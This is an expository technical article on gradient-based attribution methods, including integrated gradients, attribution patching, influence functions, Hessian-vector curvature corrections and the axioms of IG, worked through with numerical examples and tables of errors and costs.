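# Correcting Gradient-Based Attribution for Inputs, Training Data and Activations: Path Integrals, Second-Order Terms and Exact Recomputation

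## What a gradient estimates, and how to tell whether it is right

Attribution in machine learning means dividing responsibility for a model's output among parts of the input (such as the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image), training examples, or activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. The direct way to measure how much one of these matters is to change it and see how the output changes. A large model has millions or billions of candidates to test, so researchers usually estimate their effects from a gradient, which covers all of them in one calculation. This estimate extrapolates in a straight line from the model's current state, so it is inaccurate where the model's response is curved.

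### Gradients, curvature and attention

A neural network is a function built from a long chain of simple operations. Suppose that f turns a list of numbers x into a single number, such as the probability of a certain answer. The gradient, written ∇f(x), gives for each entry of x the rate at which f rises as that entry rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers also use to train networks, computes all these rates in one sweep from the output back to the input. If x changes by δ, the first-order estimate of the effect is the gradient multiplied by the size of the change:

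f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ

The estimate above leaves out the curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, and terms of third order and higher. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as x moves. For example, if f(x) = x² and x moves from 1 to 3, the gradient at 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, while the true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The second derivative is 2, so the curvature term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. This makes up the whole shortfall because a parabola, unlike a neural network, has no nonzero derivatives above the second.

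The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, too many to store. But the curvature term requires only the Hessian-vector product (HVP), Hδ, which ordinary software can compute without building the matrix, as a tutorial on ICLR Blogposts explains. One way is to compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the resulting number.

One operation inside language models gives gradients particular trouble. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and attention heads carry information from one token position to another. At each position a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, and scales the results to get scores s₁, s₂ and so on. The softmax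 function then turns the scores into attention weights:

weight on position j = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

An attention head's weights are positive and add up to one, and its output is the average of the values, weighted by them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that when only one key varies, its weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. In the flat regions the gradient is close to zero even though a large change in the input would matter, which is called saturation. At an input of 6, the standard sigmoid gives a weight of 0.998 and has a slope of 0.0025. If a change of key lowers the input from 6 to 0, the first-order estimate is that the weight drops by 0.015. It actually drops by 0.498, more than thirty times as much.

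### One question in three settings

Let t run from 0, where nothing has changed, to 1, where the change is complete, and let g(t) be the output along the way. The exact effect is g(1) − g(0). The first-order estimate is g′(0), which is how much the output would change if it kept its initial slope until t = 1. The same form applies to input features, training examples and activations, although t controls something quite different in each case.

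For an input feature, the change is a replacement, such as a grey patch for part of an image or a neutral value for an entry in a table. The replacement comes from a baseline, a reference state for comparison with the actual input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) builds its ground truth this way, from the change in the prediction after modifying or removing an input component. The result describes the model's behaviour exactly, but it may not describe what would happen in the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, separates attribution from the causal effect of an outside intervention on a feature. Gradient-based scores are relative to the chosen baseline, and they support causal claims only under assumptions, rarely stated, about how the data arose. For example, entering a higher income on a loan application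 shows the exact effect of that entry on the model's output, but a real rise in income would probably change other entries on the form as well.

For training data, the change is removing an example, and finding the exact effect requires retraining the model without it. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, treat removal as a change of weight. Every example starts with weight 1 in the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and removing an example lowers its weight to 0. The influence function estimates the effect by taking the slope of the output as the weight begins to fall from 1 and extending that slope linearly to 0. For a test prediction or test loss, the estimate for a group of examples is the sum of the estimates for its members. Koh and colleagues worked with convex models, which have a single best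 solution. With neural networks, however, two training runs on identical data can produce different models, so the exact effect has to be an average over runs.

The third kind of change happens inside the model while it runs. Kramár and colleagues give an example with two prompts, in which the model has to complete "Country:" after either "City: Barcelona" or "City: Beijing". Activation patching runs the model on the Barcelona prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, then continues the run and measures the change in the log-probability of "Spain". Each activation needs its own run, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a linear approximation, attribution patching (AtP), which multiplies the difference between an activation's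 two values by the gradient at that activation. This gives estimates for every activation in the model from two forward passes and one backward pass.

| Thing changed | Exact effect | Cost of the exact effect | Usual first-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input feature, set to its baseline | Output after the replacement minus output before | One forward pass per feature | Gradient for the feature × (baseline − actual value) |
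| Training example, removed | Output of the retrained model minus output of the original | One training run per example or group, more if training is random | Influence function |
| Activation, set to its value on another prompt | Output of the patched run minus output of the normal run | One forward pass per activation and prompt pair | AtP: gradient × (other value − actual value) |

### Units of cost

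A forward pass runs the model once from input to output, and a backward pass then computes gradients. Epoch AI finds that a backward pass typically takes about twice as many arithmetic operations as a forward pass, though the ratio ranges from one to three. The typical ratio comes from training, where a layer needs one set of gradients for its weights and another for its inputs. Attribution to features or activations can skip the weight gradients, so in ordinary linear layers its backward pass takes about as many operations as a forward pass.

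A Hessian-vector product (HVP) takes a small multiple of the time needed to compute a gradient. In an ICLR Blogposts tutorial's benchmark of three common networks, it took two to three times as long in JAX. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for two of the networks, which the tutorial attributes to immature software. A training run takes far more computation. Even a modest run of twenty epochs on 50,000 examples requires a million forward and a million backward passes on single examples.

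Published compute figures are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Kramár and colleagues count forward passes, including those used to check the top candidates by real patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, count backward passes per attention head and prompt, with 1 for AtP and 2 for an estimate that adds the curvature term through an HVP. Over a whole model the gap is much wider than twofold, because one backward pass is enough for AtP on all heads, while the second estimate needs a separate HVP for each head's change.

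### Measures of accuracy

Suppose four components have exact effects of 10, 6, 3 and 1, and a method estimates them as 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between estimate and exact effect, is 3.4. This is a poor result, about two-thirds of the average effect, but the estimates put the four components in the correct order. Rank correlation measures this agreement in order. Spearman's version is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the values' ranks. Kendall's is the share of component pairs that the two lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order. Both range from −1 to 1, and both equal 1 here.

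Rank correlation is unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order. A straight-line estimate can fall short by half everywhere, or by more for the larger effects, as in the example, without changing the ranking. Saturation harms the ranking more because it shrinks some estimates almost to zero and leaves others unchanged.

Measurements on real models also show that gradient-based estimates can rank effects well but get their sizes wrong. Koh and colleagues removed 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five datasets, with groups ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained logistic regression models each time. Influence functions ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the absolute and relative errors were often large, and the estimates were mostly too small. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples, so the good ranking is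 not guaranteed for other datasets and models. For activations, Zhang and Wang report their highest Kendall correlation for AtP, 0.72, on a factual-recall task with Gemma-2-2B. On the same task, AtP's error on the five largest effects was 52% of the whole range of exact effects.

Zhang and Wang call that last figure the top-5 relative error. It is the average absolute error on the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects. An average over all components would make a method look too accurate, because most components have almost no effect and an estimate of zero is nearly right for them. Overall rank correlation can also be high when a method badly underestimates an important component. In GPT-2, a small language model, activation patching ranked one attention head 7th on a task about who gave something to whom. AtP underestimated that head's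 effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so someone who kept only AtP's top 20 heads would have missed it.

Kramár and colleagues point out that misses of this kind are hard to detect in practice. Patching a component with a high estimate is enough to show whether it is a false positive, with little real effect. But finding all the false negatives requires patching every component, which the estimate was supposed to make unnecessary. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge a method by the total number of forward passes it needs to find and verify the K largest effects.

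*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure specific to data attribution, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, one draws random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and retrains the model on each. For each test example, the attribution method predicts each retrained model's output by summing its scores for the training examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues found 100 to 500 retrained models enough, while *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that hundreds or even thousands are typically needed.

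The LDS uses ranks, so it does not measure magnitudes. It also tests only sums of individual scores, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) stresses, so two accounts of how training examples act together get the same LDS if they imply the same individual scores. A crude approximation can therefore get a decent LDS. TRAK, the attribution method from the paper of that name, treats the network as linear in its parameters. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that, for models with fewer parameters than training examples, this approximation adds substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones.

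Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that randomness in retraining pulls the LDS towards zero, so a low score does not always mean that the attribution method is poor. Let λ be the variance from that randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset, and let R be the number of retrainings averaged per subset. In the Pearson version, the observed score is the noise-free score divided by √(1 + λ/R). They estimate λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, against 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. With five retrainings per subset, a perfect method would reach only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, but 0.98 and 0.96 on the language tasks. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-retraining score with two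 to five times fewer retrainings. Without a correction of this kind, scores from papers that used different numbers of retrainings are hard to compare.

### Whether the three settings form one family

Research on attribution to features, training data and activations developed in separate communities with separate vocabularies. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the three differ mainly in what they attribute the output to. They say that researchers in all three use perturbations, gradients or linear approximations, and can check a score by making the change whose effect it estimates. This check is the most useful point for judging corrections because it applies to all three, although the compute required ranges from a forward pass to a training run.

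The paper is a position paper, and its main text tests no corrections. Its table of methods lists no second-order gradient methods for attribution to internal components, and the paper suggests exploring the Hessian there. Zhang and Wang's HVP estimate has since filled that gap.

A correction that works in one setting may not work in another, and Zhang and colleagues describe the shared concepts as "high-level ideas, not specific algorithms". Their table puts methods that follow a path in one row, though the path may run from a baseline input to the actual input or through the successive states of a model in training. The row for second-order methods is even looser. It includes influence functions because their formula contains a Hessian, which describes how the training loss curves in the model's parameters. The formula uses the Hessian to calculate how the trained model begins to shift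 when an example loses a little weight. Even with a perfectly computed Hessian, an influence function is still a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the example, because it leaves out the curvature in the example's weight, just as AtP leaves out the curvature in the activation.

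## Choosing a repair: average along a path, add curvature, or recompute exactly

A first-order estimate uses only the slope at the start of a change. A better estimate can average the slope over several points along the way, use the Hessian to predict how the slope will vary, or recompute the nonlinear operation exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. All of these approximate the same integral, so we can use it to work out how fast their errors shrink with extra computation.

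### The exact effect as an average slope

As t runs from 0 to 1, the output is g(t) = f(x + tδ), and its slope is ∇f(x + tδ) · δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change is the integral of the slope:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ) · δ dt

Because t covers an interval of length 1, this integral is the average slope along the path. The first-order estimate replaces this average with the slope at t = 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built integrated gradients (IG) on this formula. The formula needs little smoothness, so it also holds for ReLU networks, whose units output z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

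If f is smoother, integrating by parts twice gives Taylor's theorem:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∇f(x) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + R, with R = ½ ∫₀¹ (1 − t)² g‴(t) dt

R is the remainder after the first-order estimate and the curvature term. For small changes, halving δ cuts the error to about a quarter with the first-order estimate alone and to about an eighth with the curvature term added. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. Zhang and Wang estimated L by probing the Hessian at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of the cases they tried in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, but it was loose, with median slack factors of 3.4 and 7.6.

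The choice of estimate can matter a lot when a function saturates. For example, when the input of the standard sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), moves from 5 to −1, the output falls from 0.993 to 0.269, an exact change of −0.724. The table compares estimates of this change, counting a Hessian-vector product (HVP) as one extra backward pass.

| What the estimate uses | Backward passes | Estimated change | Size of error |
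|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at 5 (first-order estimate) | 1 | −0.040 | 0.684 |
| Gradient and curvature at 5 | 2 | −0.158 | 0.566 |
| Average of the gradients at 5 and −1 | 2 | −0.610 | 0.115 |
| Average of the gradients at 5, 3 and 1 | 3 | −0.497 | 0.227 |
| Average of the gradients at 4, 2 and 0 | 3 | −0.745 | 0.021 |
| Average of the gradients at six midpoints | 6 | −0.729 | 0.004 |
| Second-order steps starting at 5, 3 and 1 | 6 | −0.773 | 0.049 |
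| The sigmoid's own values at 5 and −1 | 0 | −0.724 | 0 |

### Averaging gradients along the path

The simplest way to approximate the integral is to cut the path into K intervals and take the gradient at the start of each, which gives a left Riemann sum. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error, found by multiplying each interval's squared width by the rate at which the gradient changes there, adding the results and halving the total. With equal intervals, the error therefore falls in proportion to 1/K. The paper's algorithm, RiemannOpt, chooses the sampling points to minimise this bound, which favours short intervals where the gradient changes quickly.

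Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval is an easier improvement. If the slope is rising, the midpoint gradient is too high for the first half of the interval and too low for the second, and the errors nearly cancel. The error then falls as 1/K². *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that both rules need the same number of gradients. In the sigmoid example, going from three to six intervals roughly halves the error of the left sum, from 0.227 to 0.103, but cuts the midpoint error by a factor of five.

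Two gradients are enough if f is quadratic. The slope then changes at a constant rate along the path, so its average is the mean of its values at the two ends:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ½ [∇f(x) + ∇f(x + δ)] · δ

Averaging the gradients at the two endpoints is the trapezoid rule with one interval, which *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) notes is exact whenever the integrand is linear. For f(x) = x² between 1 and 3, the gradients are 2 and 6, and their average times the step size of 2 gives the true change of 8. This doesn't require the Hessian, because the two gradients of a quadratic differ by Hδ, and half of that difference supplies the curvature term. For other functions, averaging the gradients and adding a curvature term give different answers. In the sigmoid example, averaging the endpoint gradients gives −0.610, while the gradient and curvature at 5 give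 only −0.158, because both are almost zero there.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature extends this exactness to higher powers. With m unequally spaced and unequally weighted points, it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a graph network around this fact. It contains only linear operations and activations of the form z + θz², so L blocks produce a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ. The gradient has degree at most 2ᴸ − 1, so 2ᴸ⁻¹ points give the integral exactly, apart from rounding. A network with three such blocks needs four gradients, but one with ten needs 512. The guarantee does not extend to ordinary transformers, because softmax is not a polynomial. On the sigmoid, three Gauss–Legendre points give −0.707, only slightly closer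 to the exact value than three midpoints.

Measuring a less curved output can also help. Feng and colleagues use the logit, the score before the final softmax. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* does too, and gives avoiding saturation as a reason. In the sigmoid example the logit is z, so a first-order estimate of its change, −6, is exact. But someone who needs the change in probability still has to account for the sigmoid's curvature.

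### Adding curvature, once or in small steps

A curvature term is convenient because it uses only the original state, but it describes the bend only at that point. When the input starts at 5, the term adds −0.118 to the sigmoid estimate and leaves most of the change unexplained. It can also overshoot. If the input moves from 1 to −5, the exact change is again −0.724, but the first-order estimate is −1.180 and the curvature term lowers it to −2.815, even though a function that stays between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1. Zhang and Wang saw this kind of overshoot on one of their tasks, where the changes in activation were unusually large.

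Adding more Taylor terms would not solve the problem. The sigmoid becomes infinite at some complex inputs, and its Taylor series converges only up to the nearest of these. From 5, the nearest are ±πi, so the series converges only for changes smaller than about 5.9. The change in the example is 6, slightly beyond that limit, so the estimate diverges as terms are added.

Zhang and Wang's solution is to divide the change into K equal steps, recompute the gradient and the Hessian-vector product at the start of each, and add up the results:

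Σₖ [∇f(xₖ) · δ/K + ½ (δ/K)ᵀ H(xₖ) (δ/K)]

Each step's remainder is proportional to the cube of the step's length, so it shrinks by a factor of K³. There are K steps, so the total error is at most L‖δ‖³/(6K²). Using three steps brings the estimate for the move from 1 to −5 back from −2.815 to −0.795.

The midpoint rule's error shrinks at the same 1/K² rate as that of second-order steps. Over a short interval, its leading error is a quarter as large, and it needs half as many backward passes. When the sigmoid's input moves from 5 to −1, six backward passes give an error of 0.004 with midpoints and 0.049 with second-order steps. This advantage may not carry over to real models, where Zhang and Wang mostly found no significant difference between their multi-step method and IG with equal compute.

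Curvature terms cannot help where a function bends only at a corner. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. If x moves from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1, but the gradient and the second derivative at x = 2 are both zero. The gradients at 1.5 and 0.5, the midpoints of the path's two halves, are 0 and 1, and multiplying their average by the change in x, −2, gives the correct answer, −1. Curvature terms also cannot help in any network built only from ReLUs and linear layers, because its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

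### Recomputing the step that bends

When the bend comes from a known operation, it may be cheapest to run that operation again. Write the model as f(x) = F(u(x)), where u is the operation and F is everything after it. The ordinary first-order estimate multiplies the slope of F by the slope of u and by δ. Recomputation replaces the last two factors with the actual change in u:

F′(u(x)) × [u(x + δ) − u(x)]

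If u is the sigmoid and F is linear, this is exact. If F is curved, an error remains that depends on how much F bends over the whole jump in u. For example, if F squares the sigmoid's output, the exact change is −0.914, the first-order estimate is −0.079, and recomputing the sigmoid gives −1.439. Recomputing makes the error smaller but turns an underestimate of the drop into an overestimate.

Kramár and colleagues propose fixing saturated attention by recomputing the softmax in this way, which is a good choice if the softmax causes most of the error. Zhang and Wang argue that in the models they studied, the main error came from the network's response further downstream. Recomputing a single step at the patched component does not correct that error.

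DeepLIFT, an attribution method for input features, applies the idea at every nonlinearity. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show that its basic version is ordinary backpropagation with the slope at each nonlinear unit replaced by a secant slope. This is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, between the baseline and the actual run. Secant slopes multiply exactly along a single chain, and in the squared-sigmoid example they give −0.914.

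DeepLIFT's rule can fail when a model multiplies two variables. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). Moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (2, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1, but DeepLIFT gives each variable a score of 1, for a total of 2. IG gives them 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. DeepLIFT's secant slopes account for the bend in each ReLU but not for the product, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other.

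### Changing everything at once or one thing at a time

With several variables, there is more than one path to average along. In the notation of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), F(t₁, …, tₙ) is the output when each component i has moved a fraction tᵢ of the way to its new value. The exact effect of changing component i alone is F with tᵢ = 1 and the others at 0, minus F with all of them at 0. This equals the average of ∂F/∂tᵢ along the one-at-a-time path, on which only tᵢ rises from 0 to 1. IG averages the same derivative along the all-at-once path, on which every t rises together.

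Both averages begin with the same first-order estimate, ∂F/∂tᵢ at zero. Write Hᵢⱼ for the second derivatives of F at that point. Up to second order, the two results are:

- one-at-a-time: ∂F/∂tᵢ + ½ Hᵢᵢ
- all-at-once: ∂F/∂tᵢ + ½ (Hᵢ₁ + Hᵢ₂ + … + Hᵢₙ)

Terms that involve two different components appear only in the all-at-once result. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) separates the Hessian in the same way, into a diagonal part for isolated effects and an off-diagonal part for interactions.

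A simple example is f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and actual state (1, 1). Along the straight path, both variables equal t, so the derivative with respect to each is t, which averages ½. IG therefore gives each variable ½, and the two scores add up to the total change of 1. But setting either variable to 0 while the other stays at 1 lowers the output by 1. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for each variable, so it predicts the effect of each removal exactly, and replacing it with IG would introduce a 50% error. IG is the better choice for dividing the total change between the variables, because the plain gradients add up to 2.

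The same thing happens with the curvature term. The second derivative of x₁x₂ with respect to either variable alone is zero, so the correction for a single removal is correctly zero. For removing both together, the first-order estimate is −2 and the curvature term is +1, which add up to the true change of −1.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a harder case, min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight path x₁ is always smaller, so IG gives it all the credit and x₂ none. The Shapley value, which switches the variables to their actual values one at a time and averages over all possible orders, gives each ½. They call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", which is fair if the aim is to divide credit. But neither answer correctly predicts the effect of removing a variable, since setting either one to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The plain gradient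 is also wrong about x₂.

The choice of path also affects the amount of computation. On the all-at-once path, one backward pass at each point gives the gradients for every variable. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this path to divide measures of online activity among 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. The paper specifies that a large share is "not a claim of counterfactual causation", so a user's score does not predict what would happen without that user. On one-at-a-time paths, each variable needs separate gradients, and a single forward pass at the end of the path already gives the exact effect. The extra computation needed to average several gradients along such a path is therefore hard to justify.

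A single Hessian-vector product has a similar limitation. Multiplying the Hessian by the whole change gives each component the sum of its row, as the all-at-once path requires. The isolated effects depend only on the diagonal entries, so exact corrections take a separate product for each component. Random probes can estimate the whole diagonal with less computation. This method multiplies the Hessian by a vector of random plus and minus ones, multiplies the result entry by entry by the same vector, and averages over several draws so that the off-diagonal terms tend to cancel. Zhang, Zheng and Wang test such probes as a substitute for exact measurements.

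Integrated Hessians, which averages second derivatives along a path, is designed to measure interactions between features rather than to correct attributions. Zhang and Wang calculate that, when used as a correction for a single patch, it gives δᵀHδ a weight of ¼ instead of the ½ that Taylor's theorem requires. It did worse than their multi-step method on all nine tasks where they compared the two, which they attribute to its different purpose rather than to a flaw in the method.

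### How far one Taylor expansion covers the methods

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that many feature attribution methods fit a single formula. They expand the model's output around the baseline into a sum of terms, each a product of powers of the variables' changes from the baseline. A term with one variable is an independent effect, and a term with several is an interaction effect. They prove that each method's score for a variable is a weighted sum of these terms, so the methods differ only in the weights.

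In one example, a model scores a scene as a study room using the formula 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three present, removing the book alone lowers the score by 5, so attribution by removal credits the book with the whole interaction. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ because it divides the interaction equally among the three objects. The table shows the fraction of a term that each method assigns to a variable raised to the power k in that term.

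| Method | Fraction of the term | For x₁x₂ | For x₁²x₂x₃² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the actual state × change from baseline | k | 1, 1 | 2, 1, 2 |
| Replacing one variable | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| IG | k ÷ sum of all powers in the term | ½, ½ | ⅖, ⅕, ⅖ |
| Shapley value | 1 ÷ number of variables in the term | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

The first row follows from differentiating the expansion, and it explains the product example. The plain gradient gives the exact effect of removing a variable if that variable never appears with a power above one. At higher powers, it counts the term too many times. The share of a term that IG assigns to a variable depends on the other variables in the term.

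The first row also differs from the account by Deng and colleagues, who describe gradient times input as a first-order term that ignores all higher-order terms. Their proof takes that term from an expansion at the actual input, but they expand the other methods at the baseline. At the baseline (0, 0), the first-order terms of x₁x₂ are zero, yet gradient times input gives each variable 1.

Changing the expansion point even reversed one of their conclusions. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020), an earlier version that expanded at the input, concluded that replacing one variable at a time had a large approximation error. The 2023 version concludes that the method satisfies the same criterion. The measured effect is the same in both cases, but the expansion at the input has no interaction terms for it because only one variable changes, while the expansion at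 the baseline includes every interaction that involves the variable.

Deng and colleagues judge methods by three principles: a method should leave out little of the expansion, give no part of a term to variables outside it, and divide each term completely. IG and the Shapley value satisfy all three. One-at-a-time replacement fails the third because it gives the full interaction to every variable involved. This is a sensible reason not to use it to divide credit, but it still measures the effect of a removal exactly. Deng and colleagues also say that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal.

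Their numerical tests are also narrower than the theory. They checked seven of the fourteen methods on quadratic functions and a small sigmoid network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and kept only first- and second-order terms. The fitting errors were below 3%, but the baselines were random perturbations of the input, and the tests left out ReLU networks and DeepLIFT. For DeepLIFT, the theory mainly describes how scores pass through a layer. The paper assigns it the same weights as IG, but the counterexample from Ancona and colleagues shows that these weights cannot hold for a whole network with multiplications.

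Part of the framework does not depend on a Taylor series. Deng and colleagues prove that the total interaction among a set of variables can be calculated by adding and subtracting model outputs with different variables set to the baseline. For two variables it is f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the baseline values. These totals are enough to calculate one-at-a-time effects and Shapley values, even for ReLU networks or large changes. IG's weights depend on the power of each variable in each Taylor term, so they require a series that converges. For the sigmoid with its baseline at −1, the series converges only within about 3.3 of the baseline, and an input at 5 is 6 away. The integral that defines IG still gives the correct total there, but we cannot use the expansion to explain how that total arises.

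## Attributing an output to input features with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) compares a model's output on an actual input with its output on a baseline, and divides the difference among the input features. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose one number as the output, such as the logit of the predicted class or the difference between the logits of two possible answers.
2. Choose a baseline, b, with the same shape as the input, x.
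3. Choose a path from b to x. Standard IG uses the straight line, on which all features change together.
4. Choose a number of points, m, and compute the gradient at m points along the path. Average the gradients and multiply each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(b). If they differ by more than a few percent, increase m and repeat.

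With t = 0 at the baseline and t = 1 at the actual input, the score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

### Why the scores add up

Let g(t) = f(b + t(x − b)) be the output along the path. By the chain rule, its slope is a sum with one term for each feature:

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(b) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the IG scores on the right. The scores therefore add up to the change in output, a property called completeness.

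Completeness lets us read attributions as shares of the output. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target such as a protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

A plain gradient can give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. In the saturating ReLU example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, gradient times change gives x a score of 0, even though x is the only feature. IG gives the correct score of 1.

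The original paper assumed only that the function is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere, which is not enough to prove completeness. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample, because it rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, as long as the gradient exists at almost every point of the path.

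The path can run through points where the gradient does not exist. For max(x₁, x₂), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along a kink where neither partial derivative exists. Software still returns gradients there, but they depend on how the function is written. With the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ attributes the whole output to x₂, while the equivalent ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ attributes it to x₁. Scores are also unstable near the kink, where moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) shifts the whole score from x₁ to x₂. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) show in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that IG can be this sensitive in networks with ReLU or max operations, but not in models whose gradient changes at a bounded rate.

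### Axioms and the claim that IG is unique

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. They therefore argued for IG from its properties. Besides completeness, these are:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature's score is not zero.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
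- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function give the same scores.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal.

DeepLIFT, which replaces slopes with secant slopes, lacks implementation invariance, so it can give different scores for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two such networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), IG gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second.

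The IG formula is much older than its use on neural networks. Economists know it as Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. In that setting, f is the cost of meeting several people's demands, and the baseline is zero demand. All demands grow proportionally from zero to their full amounts, and each person pays their demand times its average marginal cost along that path. If the cost depends only on total demand, each person pays in proportion to their demand.

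The original paper also made two uniqueness claims that were wrong as stated. The first was that path methods, which integrate gradients along some path, are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry, apart from methods that average over several paths.

The first claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem by Eric Friedman, who assumed that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share. But a neural network's output can fall as its inputs grow. Lundstrom and colleagues note that a path that doubles back still satisfies all four axioms, but it can give a feature a negative score even when the output rises with every feature. This can't happen on a monotone path, where each feature moves only towards its final value. They correct the claim by adding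 an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline to the input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the averages over monotone paths, which include both IG and the Shapley value.

The second claim fails because symmetry applies only to features whose values match. Lerma and Lucas construct a rule that follows a straight line when two features have matching values and a curve when they don't. They call the example artificial and see no reason to use it in place of the straight line.

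Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, found four sets of conditions that do single out IG.

| Methods considered | Conditions that only IG satisfies |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry, and scores that stay the same when a feature changes units, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius |
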